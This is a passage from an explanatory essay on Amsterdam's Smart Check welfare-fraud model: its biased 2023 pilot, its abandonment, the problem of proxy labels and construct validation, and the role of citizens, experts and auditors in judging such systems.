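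In 2023 the city tried the model on nearly 1,600 new applications. It flagged more people than the caseworkers did and was no better at finding real problems. The model was biased again, this time in the opposite direction, against Dutch nationals and women. The city ended the pilot that November, after spending roughly €500,000.

The methods partly worked, because they led the city to abandon a bad system early. But a model that passed its bias test on old cases failed on new ones, so a single audit before launch was not enough. The city gave several versions of the model to journalists at Lighthouse Reports and two partner news organisations. Lighthouse found that the model was more likely to wrongly flag applicants with children, a bias the city had never tested for.

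### Checking what the measure measures

Smart Check had another weakness that ordinary tests might not reveal. The city wanted to find applications with serious errors, but the model learned from the recorded results of 3,400 past investigations, which are a proxy for such errors. Sennay Ghebreab, an AI researcher at the University of Amsterdam, warned that the model could learn the investigators' mistakes.

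Suppose investigators check 1,000 applicants from each of two groups and find all 100 in each group who made serious errors. They also wrongly record errors for 90 innocent people in the first group and 18 in the second, so their files show 190 errors in the first group and 118 in the second. A model that predicted the files perfectly would treat the first group as 1.6 times as risky. Testing it on held-back files would show the same difference, because those files contain the same mistakes. A bias audit could also miss the problem if it counts a flag as wrong only when investigators cleared the applicant, because the 90 innocent people would then count as correctly flagged.

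Social scientists call the remedy construct validation. Someone states what the proxy should represent, finds an independent measure of it, and checks whether the two agree equally well in every group. Amsterdam could have asked different investigators to re-examine a random sample of files without seeing the first result. The study of the hospital algorithm used a similar method when it compared costs with illness. The method requires expertise, access to records and a second measure, and a bank, for example, has no second measure for the people it refuses. A valid measure also doesn't show that the goal is good. Profiling everyone who asked the city for help could have been wrong even if it had predicted errors perfectly.

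### Whether this hands judgement to experts

All the methods for judging whole systems depend on people with technical training, so citizens may fear that experts will decide what counts as fair. Amsterdam's experience with Smart Check gives them some reason to. The city's data protection officer, its personal data commission and the consultancy Deloitte all approved the system, but the Participation Council, a panel of 15 welfare recipients, advocates and others, rejected it. The panel persuaded the city to drop several inputs, including age. In March 2022 it asked the city to abandon the experiment, arguing that it was disproportionate when only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent. Its members also feared discrimination, and the pilot showed that this fear was justified. The elected city council learned of the project only in the month the pilot was due to begin.

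The panel's members had long said that the existing system discriminated, but they could not show which groups caseworkers were wrongly flagging. Experts did so with a statistical test. Their finding matters because the city went back to those caseworkers when it dropped Smart Check.

Experts should measure how often a system wrongly flags each group, but it isn't their job to decide that those rates should be equal, because researchers have proposed dozens of definitions of fairness, some of them incompatible. Tests also can't settle whether a city should profile welfare applicants at all. Elisabeth IJmker, an Amsterdam councillor, called such questions "something you cannot put into a checkbox". Elected politicians made the final decision in Amsterdam. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the city's project history, councillors asked for an extra technical session, questioned the team about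 bias and then agreed to end the project. They could have had the same discussion before the city built anything.

A right of appeal may not satisfy the people affected if they had no say earlier. Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged* reports that a hypothetical right of appeal raised benefit recipients' trust in AI only slightly, and that the researchers want vulnerable groups to help design such systems. Technical designs don't remove the need for this participation. Leonelli proposes that experts write out the reasoning for benefit decisions in advance as a network of linked probabilities, so that a claimant could dispute a particular step, but doesn't settle who should control the network or on what authority.

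Citizens also have some protection if the experts who check a system don't work for the people who run it. One auditor in New York labelled tools "passed", and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which it had failed one. The state comptroller and the journalists in Amsterdam had more freedom to criticise but less power to change anything. McDonough (2026), in *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance*, reports that New York City had only partly carried out the comptroller's 2023 recommendations on government AI. Outside experts also need access, which most institutions don't grant, though Amsterdam did. Lay people may be unable to run a bias test, but they can help choose the groups it covers. A panel of welfare recipients, for example, could easily have suggested including parents.
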